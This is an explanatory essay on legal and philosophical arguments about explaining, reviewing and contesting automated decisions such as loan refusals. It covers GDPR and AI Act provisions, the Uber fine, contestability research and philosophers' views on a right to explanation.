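The results on noticing bias may not carry over to language models. In the experiment with professors and teachers, people objected more when the explanation highlighted words associated with gender. If a language model never mentions gender, reviewers don't get that cue and might object less. But this is a guess, because none of the experiments described here gave reviewers a biased recommendation together with the model's own reasons for it.

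Reviewers might also lose their advantage in information. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County recognised faulty scores partly because they knew things about the family that the score did not reflect. If a language model has read the whole file, including the letter about the hospital, the reviewer has less to add. The reviewer can still phone the woman or check a stated reason against her records. The reason does not have to be faithful for this check to be useful, since an officer can correct a false statement about her debts without knowing whether it caused the refusal.

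## What do legal rights to explanation, human review and appeal achieve?

The woman whose bank refused her a loan cannot run the bank's model or audit its decisions. Depending on where she lives, though, she may have a legal right to be given reasons, to have a member of staff review the decision, or to contest it. A right to reasons relies largely on the technology-centred response, because someone has to work out why the model gave her that score, while rights to review and appeal rely on the sociotechnical response.

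| Law | Decisions it covers | What it offers the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 (EU) | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information about the logic, human intervention, a chance to contest |
| AI Act, Article 14 (EU) | Decisions made with high-risk AI systems | Nothing she can claim herself, but the system must allow human oversight |
| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | Significant decisions based on a high-risk system's output, even if a person makes them | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
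| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention, a chance to contest |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (US) | Credit refusals, whoever or whatever makes them | The main specific reasons |

### What the laws require

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Other articles require it to provide "meaningful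 information about the logic involved".

Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have strengthened these rights. In SCHUFA (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, a German credit agency argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise applicants would usually get no explanation, because the lender usually cannot explain the score and the agency, which can, would have no duty to.

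Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, began when a mobile phone company refused someone a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. Sending the formula would not be enough, since most people could not understand it. The Court suggested it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. Such an explanation would be close to a counterfactual one.

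The judgment also limits secrecy in a way that no explanation method can. An agency that claims a trade secret must submit the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. But the agency still seems to have some choice about which changes in the data to mention, so a bank could leave out the woman's postcode.

The AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026). Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee these systems and, where appropriate, disregard, override or stop them. Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision that they believe has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*).

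Amendments published on EUR-Lex in July 2026 postponed Article 14 to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind. They left the date for Article 86 at 2 August 2026, so that article should already apply. Its effect until December 2027 is uncertain, however, because the amendments also postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk.

The amendments also exempt high-risk systems already in use by the postponed date from the Act unless their design later changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private bank that keeps its old model could therefore avoid both duties for years, but it would still have to comply with the GDPR.

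Article 22 of the GDPR may change too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning it into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. A compromise text drafted by the member states appeared to drop this change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a digital rights network. The member states agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and negotiations on the final law come next (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

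The United Kingdom has already relaxed its version of the rule. Since 5 February 2026, organisations there have been allowed to make significant automated decisions if they provide safeguards, unless the decision uses sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. This makes only a limited difference for the woman, because lenders in the EU can often rely on the contract exception and must then give her similar safeguards.

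American law instead requires lenders to give the specific main reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a model made the decision. Under the rules, failing to reach a qualifying score is not a sufficient reason, so the woman's letter, which mentioned only an "insufficient score", would be unlawful. But a lender can write "length of residence" without saying how long would have been enough, and the law gives her no right to have a person reconsider the refusal.

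Some American states have gone further. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, entitled people to reasons for an adverse decision, a chance to correct wrong data and, where technically feasible, an appeal to a human reviewer. The legislature postponed the law in 2025, before these rights took effect. California's privacy regulator has adopted rules on automated decisions that apply from January 2027.

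### When does human review count?

Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities require meaningful human involvement, "not a token review", by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Otherwise, any organisation could escape Article 22 by hiring someone to approve every decision. California's rules similarly require the reviewer to know how to interpret the output, consider it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

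The largest penalty under Article 22 so far concerned decisions that no human reviewed. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers suspected of fraud or with low customer ratings, and permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while suspended. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions, made from 2018 to 2022.

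*Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, says the suspensions were classed as automated decisions because of "the complete absence of human intervention". Uber has appealed against the authority's decision. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports Uber's response that its policies include human reviews. Uber also argues that the fine is disproportionate because few drivers were affected. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* gives the company's figure of 126 drivers deactivated in Europe in 2021 because of low ratings. That figure excludes other years and other reasons for suspension, such as suspected fraud.

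In an earlier Dutch dispute, it was less clear whether the decisions were fully automated. Drivers whom Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud went to court, and Uber replied that its staff had reviewed their cases. A court in Amsterdam accepted this in 2021. In 2023 the court of appeal ruled for the drivers, because Uber had not shown that the staff's involvement was much more than symbolic. The burden of proof matters a great deal in such cases because only the company has the records.

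Regulators are still working out what a company must show. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* describes the regulator's draft guidance, which says reviewers need real power to overrule the algorithm and must use it when warranted. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights reported in September 2026 that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) summarises the committee's standard as a reviewer informed and independent enough to form a view not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that the reviewer needs permission and enough time to act on that view.

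Records of overrides are useful evidence but can mislead. Suppose a bank's staff reversed three of 1,000 refusals. A perfect reviewer would have reversed ten if 1% of the refusals were wrong, and 100 if 10% were wrong. To judge whether three is suspiciously low, a regulator has to recheck a random sample of the refusals.

These tests concern the conditions of review, such as the reviewer's authority and information, more than its results. The law can rule out reviews that are an obvious formality, but the experiments on reviewers suggest that a reviewer could satisfy every test and still correct few errors.

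Meaningful review can also remove the woman's right under Article 22 to contest her refusal. If a loan officer properly considers every refusal, the decisions are no longer solely automated, and the article no longer applies. Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap because it covers decisions that people make using a system's output, but it entitles her only to an explanation, not to have the decision reconsidered.

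### Who uses these rights?

In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argue that a right to an explanation is probably not the remedy people need. Most people lack the time, money and expertise to use such rights well. Edwards and Veale warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which the law appears to give people control while leaving most of the work to them. They compare this with online privacy notices, which people accept without reading.

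To use her rights, the woman would have to learn that a model was involved and that she can object, then request an explanation, understand it, find evidence and pursue a complaint. She could drop out at any step. PPC Land reports a survey by the Dutch authority in which nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention.

An individual explanation also reveals little about discrimination, so Edwards and Veale place more hope in other parts of the GDPR, such as certification by outside bodies and the assessments that organisations must make before risky data processing. These measures put the work on experts or the organisation.

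Data on American health insurance appeals support much of this argument, although both staff and software issue the denials. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that people with plans from the federal insurance marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023. Insurers reversed 44% of the appealed denials.

Appeals were more common in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of public insurance for older Americans. Its insurers denied about 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of these denials, and 81.7% of the appeals succeeded at least partly. The share of all denials that appeals overturned was therefore

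0.117 × 0.817 = 9.6%, or about 306,000

People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so we can't assume that 82% of all denials were wrong. But if even 11% of the denials that nobody appealed were wrong, they would outnumber those corrected on appeal.

Appeals can also widen gaps between groups. In *The Assessment Gap*, Carlos Avenancio-León and Troup Howard studied property tax valuations, which American local governments often produce with statistical models. In Cook County, Illinois, Black and Hispanic homeowners were less likely to appeal and, if they did, less likely to win. When they won, they received smaller reductions. Even a process that decided every appeal correctly would favour groups that appeal more often.

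The best evidence for individual rights comes from credit reports. Americans can see the file that a credit agency holds on them and dispute errors, which the agency must investigate. A 2013 study by the US Federal Trade Commission tested this with 1,001 consumers. About 26% found a possible error that could affect their credit score. After disputes, 21% of the 1,001 had a report corrected, 13% saw a score change, and about 5% moved into a better risk category.

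These are real corrections, and some would lower the cost of a loan. It probably helped that the researchers guided participants through their reports, which most people have to read alone, and that the errors were often factual ones that a document could disprove. Such a right would help much less when the file is accurate but the prediction made from it is wrong.

The Uber case shows that rights can also work through collective complaints to regulators. Drivers took their complaints to a French human rights organisation, which in 2020 filed a collective complaint on behalf of 171 of them. French and Dutch regulators then investigated, so the drivers didn't need an explanation of the software or the means to sue. This route avoids much of the burden that Edwards and Veale describe.

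But the decision took six years, and an administrative fine does not compensate the drivers. Uber had already ended the practices by then, though the complaint or the investigation may have contributed to that. The threat of a large fine may also deter other companies. That effect could be much bigger than the effect on these drivers, but it is hard to measure. Deterrence also depends on whether courts uphold the fines. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had been annulled or was under challenge.

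### Making decisions easier to contest

The GDPR gives people a right to contest certain decisions but sets out almost no procedure for doing so. The organisation normally has a month to tell the person what it has done about the challenge. The GDPR doesn't specify who must review it or what evidence counts, so a bank could send the woman's objection back to the officer who approved the refusal.

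Research on contestability examines how to make it practical for people to challenge algorithmic decisions. *Contestable AI by Design*, by Kars Alfrink and colleagues, reviews this research and proposes features for the system and practices for the organisation that uses it. For example, it recommends that people be able to request human review and that outsiders have tools to scrutinise the system. It also recommends that the organisation monitor the system after introducing it and act on any problems it finds.

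An appeal normally corrects one decision and leaves the rule alone. If 50 people win appeals against the same postcode penalty, the bank has good reason to remove it for everyone, including those who never appealed. An organisation may not do this voluntarily. The Australian government, for example, kept using income averaging after a tribunal had rejected it in many individual cases. An appeal system therefore needs someone who looks for patterns in successful appeals and has the power to change the rule.

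In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Mireia Yurrita and colleagues directly compare explanation, human oversight and the ability to contest a decision. In their experiment, 267 people considered a loan decision made with an algorithm. The researchers varied whether the process included each of these three features, then measured how fair participants thought the information and the procedure were.

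Explanations made the information seem fairer, and a chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. Both judgements contributed to how fair participants found the decision overall. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight had an effect.

This result supports offering both explanations and appeals, since they seem to meet different needs, but it does not show that either reduces wrong refusals. Participants judged a description of an appeal process, so they might have rated a process that rejects every appeal just as highly. Human oversight could reduce errors without making a decision seem fairer, and the study may have been too small to detect a modest effect on perceptions.

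Participants' comments also revealed some conflicts. More information could help them understand a decision, but it could also overwhelm them. They wanted human involvement but also a quick answer. They also wanted the lender to consider personal circumstances while treating everyone consistently. An appeal is one way to manage the last two conflicts, because the lender can decide most cases quickly by a common rule and spend more time on people who say the rule does not fit them.

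### Using error patterns to force disclosure

Individual rights depend on the applicant to start the process, but Cofone and Strandburg propose a trigger that does not require the applicant to act. They are concerned with deliberate secrecy, which organisations usually defend by claiming that disclosure would allow gaming or reveal a trade secret. Either claim may be true, but an organisation may also use it to hide a badly designed model. Outsiders cannot easily tell which, so Cofone and Strandburg argue that the organisation should not decide for itself how much to disclose.

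They treat organisations that make important decisions about people as agents of the public. An agent may put its own interests ahead of the people it is supposed to serve. For example, a bank loses money when a borrower defaults, but when it wrongly refuses a loan, most of the harm falls on the applicant. The bank therefore has little reason to look for wrong refusals.

Their proposal starts with figures on how often the system makes each kind of error, and for which groups. These figures reveal neither the formula nor any trade secret. As an invented example, suppose a bank reports these results. It has estimated the wrong refusals by approving a random sample of people whom its model would have refused.

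| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved | 800 | 600 |
| Approved, but defaulted | 60 | 20 |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 60 | 120 |
| Would repay, in total | 800 | 700 |
| Share of good payers refused | 7.5% | 17% |

Good payers in Group B are more than twice as likely to be refused as those in Group A. Wrong refusals and wrong approvals are balanced in Group A, but Group B has six wrong refusals for every wrong approval. Under the proposal, strong disparities or one-sided errors like these would create a presumption in favour of disclosure, which the bank would have to rebut.

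The bank might answer that it has less information about Group B, so fewer of the group's good payers can show that they are likely to repay. Even if this is true, it may not be an adequate defence, because the bank may be able to collect better data. If the answer is inadequate, the bank would have to disclose more, such as the nature of its training data or the main choices in the model's design.

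Disclosure can be partial. A regulator could examine details that competitors never see, while applicants learn what they can improve. Cofone and Strandburg consider applicants to be gaming an algorithm only when they gain a favourable decision they do not deserve. An applicant who pays off debt because she knows it matters has become a safer borrower, so the bank has no good reason to prevent that.

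The proposal suits the problem better than an individual right to explanation, because it uses evidence that no single applicant has and puts the burden on the organisation. It would also give regulators a reason to investigate before a scandal. But it is a proposed legal framework, and its effect on decisions has not yet been tested.

It would also be hard to apply in lending. Most banks do not approve random samples of risky applicants, so they cannot calculate the last three rows of the table. Small banks may have too few applicants for the differences to mean much. A bank also needs to know each applicant's group, which is often sensitive information. The amended AI Act lets organisations that use high-risk systems process such data under strict conditions when strictly necessary to detect bias, but it does not require them to check for bias.

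Error patterns would also not reveal an unjustifiable rule that predicts equally well for every group, such as a penalty for shopping at discount stores. People can't object to the rule until someone learns that it exists, and one refused applicant's request for an explanation may be enough to reveal it.

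## Is an explanation owed even when it changes no decision?

Suppose the woman's bank refuses two other applicants. It uses a black-box model to turn down Anna, who would have defaulted, but nobody can say why the model gave her a low score. It uses a points score to turn down Ben, who would have repaid, and tells him that it refuses anyone who missed two payments in the past year. Ben missed his while he was seriously ill.

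If explanations matter only because they help to correct wrong decisions, the bank owes Anna no explanation, since one would not have got her the loan. Some philosophers think it may owe her one anyway. Others doubt that the bank could supply a good enough explanation, or that it is fair to demand more of a model than of a loan officer.

### Explanation as a means of self-advocacy

Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do at their own discretion. To justify such a limit, one has to show that it protects an important and widespread interest against a threat, that it does so better than the alternatives, and that its cost is tolerable. The argument for a right to explanation runs as follows:

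1. People have an interest in "informed self-advocacy". This means having a say in the rules, planning their own conduct to meet them, and getting mistakes and unfair decisions put right.
2. This interest is especially important in hierarchical institutions that people cannot reasonably avoid. The people in charge have power over others but limited knowledge of their lives. Such an institution is fair and legitimate only if those subject to it can speak up for themselves.
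3. Opacity threatens this ability. In Washington, D.C., for example, teachers lost their jobs partly because of a complex, proprietary scoring model, and could find nobody to explain why.
4. Explanations protect the ability better than other information does.
5. Institutions can provide them at a tolerable cost.

The fourth step needs the most defence, because evidence of unfairness might seem enough. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled jobs he was qualified for and got none. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most people in Behm's position have no lawyer in the family and would not have seen what the test result meant. To contest a rule, they need to know why the employer thinks it is appropriate.

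Vredenburgh has two kinds of explanation in mind. One states the rule and the main reasons for it, which helps people criticise the rule or its application. The other states what people in general can do to bring about the result the rule rewards, such as repaying a loan. Neither is a SHAP chart or a counterfactual. The bank might tell Anna that it compares debt with income because people with heavy repayments often default. This would not describe how the model calculated her score.

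These general explanations cost less to provide than personal ones, and Vredenburgh would also give people free help from experts, much like the help caseworkers give people who claim benefits. The bank could keep a complex model and explain it through simpler rules, but a simplified account can omit the rule that someone needs to contest. Vredenburgh accepts that some systems are too complex to explain well. The right forbids using such a system to distribute serious harms or things to which people are entitled if they have no chance to learn how to meet the rules.

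The right protects an ability, so it still applies when a particular explanation would change nothing. There is also a practical reason to include Anna, since the bank does not know which of its refusals are wrong and so cannot explain only those.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, object that cases where only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision are too rare and scattered to support a right to explanation. Evidence that such cases are common would weaken this objection, but even if they are rare, that may not settle the question. Few people would conclude that defendants have no right to a lawyer if most would get the same verdict without one.

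### Can a model supply reasons?

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, agrees that explanations would be valuable but doubts that automated systems can supply the ones people need.

Suppose a bank tells a mortgage applicant that it refused her because she lacked a long loan history. This may be enough if she only wants to do better next time, but not if she wants to know whether the refusal was fair. For that, she needs to know whether loan history counted because it shows responsible borrowing or merely because it goes with being affluent.

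Taylor sees three obstacles to a right to an explanation. In a complex system, it may be impossible to find out what made the difference. A model may also have no reasons, in which case it makes no sense to ask for them. Finally, organisations would face far more scrutiny than bank managers did, and a right that imposes such a burden needs a very strong justification.

The first obstacle is often manageable in lending, because a bank can rerun its model with altered inputs. The second is serious for patterns the model found by itself, because nobody chose them for a reason. But people at the bank did choose the model, its inputs and the outcome it predicts, and they can give reasons for those choices. Taylor considers the idea that a system has reasons by proxy, through the organisation that uses it, and objects that organisations often keep their reasons secret. A right to explanation could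 remove that secrecy, though, so secrecy is a poor argument against the right.

Vredenburgh's right largely avoids the second obstacle because it requires the institution to justify its rules. Vredenburgh and Taylor disagree when the bank cannot give that justification because it does not know what rule its model follows. Vredenburgh would then forbid the model if the stakes were high enough, while Taylor would judge it by its results.

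Taylor proposes that consistently favouring the rich or promoting racist policies is enough to condemn a system, whatever lies behind its decisions. Taylor compares this with the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which focuses on what women face rather than what misogynists think.

Taylor admits that the proposal needs development and that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect individual autonomy. This is a large gap, because Anna could not use approval rates for different groups to decide whether to pay off a debt or look for another lender. Many outcomes in lending also remain unknown.

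### Are people any less opaque?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that people who demand to see inside algorithms are applying a double standard, because nobody can see inside a human decision-maker either. A loan officer may turn down an untidy applicant on a hunch and then sincerely give the applicant's income as the reason. Even judges, who must give reasons, cannot show how their minds arrived at the weight they gave each factor.

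Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation and dispute only what form the explanation should take. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explanations in terms of physics, design, and beliefs and desires. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, describing her neurons would not help anyone understand her decision. Likewise, an applicant needs to know which factors counted most, not the numbers inside a neural network. Zerilli and colleagues criticise a British parliamentary committee that wanted to delay the use of some systems until they could give a "full and satisfactory explanation", fearing that this would keep out tools that decide better than people do.

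They think the standard should depend on what is at stake, whether a person or a machine decides. They would probably accept a stricter standard for machines if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

One reply is that Anna can question a loan officer, and the bank can discipline an officer who decides badly. Zerilli and colleagues answer that people need the threat of punishment because their motives can lead them astray, whereas machines have no such motives. They overlook the bank, which has motives and chose the model. Holding an officer responsible also gives Anna someone who must answer her objection. But the bank could also appoint someone to answer objections to a model's decisions, so this reply supports having accountable staff more than it supports seeing inside the model.

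A better reply is that giving a reason can influence a person's later choices. In experiments on "choice blindness", researchers asked people to pick the more attractive of two faces, secretly handed them the other picture, and asked them to justify their choice. Most did not notice and gave reasons for a choice they had not made, which supports Zerilli and colleagues. But when the researchers repeated the question later, people tended to pick the face they had defended. Some philosophers conclude that giving a reason partly commits a person to acting on it. A loan officer who tells Ben that two missed payments rule him out will find it awkward to approve the next applicant with two, whereas producing a SHAP chart does not constrain the model's later decisions.

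Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, is willing to grant that AI can be as transparent as people, but argues that its hidden processes may be more dangerous. Hidden processes in people are fairly stable and similar from one person to the next, whereas AI systems vary widely and change quickly, so they may discriminate in new ways that are harder to detect. The language models that favoured loan applications written in a formal tone are a mild example.

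Hill overstates the opposing view, since Zerilli and colleagues say they are inclined to join calls for more transparency. The danger Hill describes is also a reason to test systems thoroughly, which does not always require explaining them.

### Explanations that move the blame

Explanations might even make it harder to hold the right people responsible. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) start from the idea that people blame others partly for the reasons behind their actions. A system that produces post hoc explanations seems to have reasons, so people may blame the system and overlook the company that built it.

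People may also blame the person affected by the decision. If the bank tells the woman that she would have got the loan with £4,500 less debt, the refusal can look like her own fault, even though she had no influence over the rule and may have had no spare money. A company could encourage this impression to protect itself. Lima and colleagues add that staff who use a system may take blame that belongs to its developers, because the staff are closer to the harmful decision.

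They recommend using readable models rather than post hoc explanations, testing any explanations on the people who will receive them, and replacing voluntary promises with binding regulation.

Their prediction is plausible, but they do not test it. They cite experiments in which people blamed AI systems for harm. In one, people blamed systems that made bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges. That evidence concerns AI in general and does not show that explanations increase the blame. A readable model would not necessarily protect applicants either. Ben's points score is readable, and it makes it very easy to say that he should have paid on time.

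### Explanation without transparency

In *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*, the sociologist Elena Esposito (2023) separates explaining a system from making it transparent. She relies on Niklas Luhmann's theory that people who communicate each form their own understanding of what the other says, rather than receiving the other's thoughts. Someone who explains a decision therefore restates the matter in a way that fits the question, without revealing any brain processes. The explanation succeeds if the listener understands enough to respond, object or elaborate.

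On this view, a bank can keep its most accurate model and explain its decisions afterwards, in different ways for different people. The explanation may even use information that the model does not use. Esposito acknowledges that a successful explanation does not guarantee that people will use the results well.

This is a good description of how people explain themselves to each other, but it sets too low a standard for explanations when someone wants to contest a decision. If the bank tells the woman that her debt was the problem when it was really her postcode, she can respond, object and elaborate, but only about the wrong thing. Esposito wants explanations to help people contest what a machine has done, and for that they must be accurate enough for people to challenge the real cause. Vredenburgh therefore requires explanations to be true as well as intelligible.

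### Judging the two refusals

None of these writers discusses Anna and Ben, but their arguments imply the following verdicts.

| Position | Anna: correct refusal, no explanation | Ben: wrong refusal, clear explanation | Evidence that could change the holder's mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vredenburgh | Wrongs her, unless the bank can at least state and justify its general rules | Still wrongs him if the bank cannot justify the rule or he cannot appeal | Another safeguard helps people speak up for themselves just as well, or explanations cost too much |
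| Taylor | Acceptable if the system's overall results are good | A bad result, whatever the explanation | Banks can reliably supply the reasons people need |
| Zerilli and colleagues | Unacceptable if the bank cannot even name the main factors | The explanation is adequate, but the decision is not | People's stated reasons predict their decisions much better than explanations of AI predict its decisions |
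| Lima and colleagues | The developer remains responsible for the system | The explanation may make Ben look responsible | Explanations do not change whom people blame |
| Esposito | Communication has failed, because Anna cannot respond | Communication has succeeded if Ben can object | Little, because this is mainly a definition of explanation |

Ben's clear explanation does not make up for the mistake on any of the positions. It is still worth something to him because it shows that the rule ignores illness. But as Vredenburgh points out, an explanation cannot get a decision overturned without an appeals process.

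Vredenburgh's position does not depend on explanations changing the number of wrong refusals, but its claim that people need reasons and not just evidence can be tested. A bank could give some refused applicants only the factors that counted against them, and give others the rule and the reasons for it as well. If people with good grounds to object were no more likely to do so in the second group, the case for this kind of explanation would be weaker. The experiments on loan recommendations do not test this, because their participants judged other people's applications, not refusals of their own.

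Anna could also object to the bank's refusal even if she could do nothing with an explanation. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that automated decision-making sometimes violates duties of consideration that decision-makers owe to the people they judge. If the bank cannot tell whether its model refused Anna on relevant grounds, it may have failed in such a duty even though she would have defaulted. Counting wrong decisions cannot refute this argument, but it can show how much accuracy the bank would lose by fulfilling the duty. In lending the loss may be small, since readable models can be almost as accurate as black boxes.
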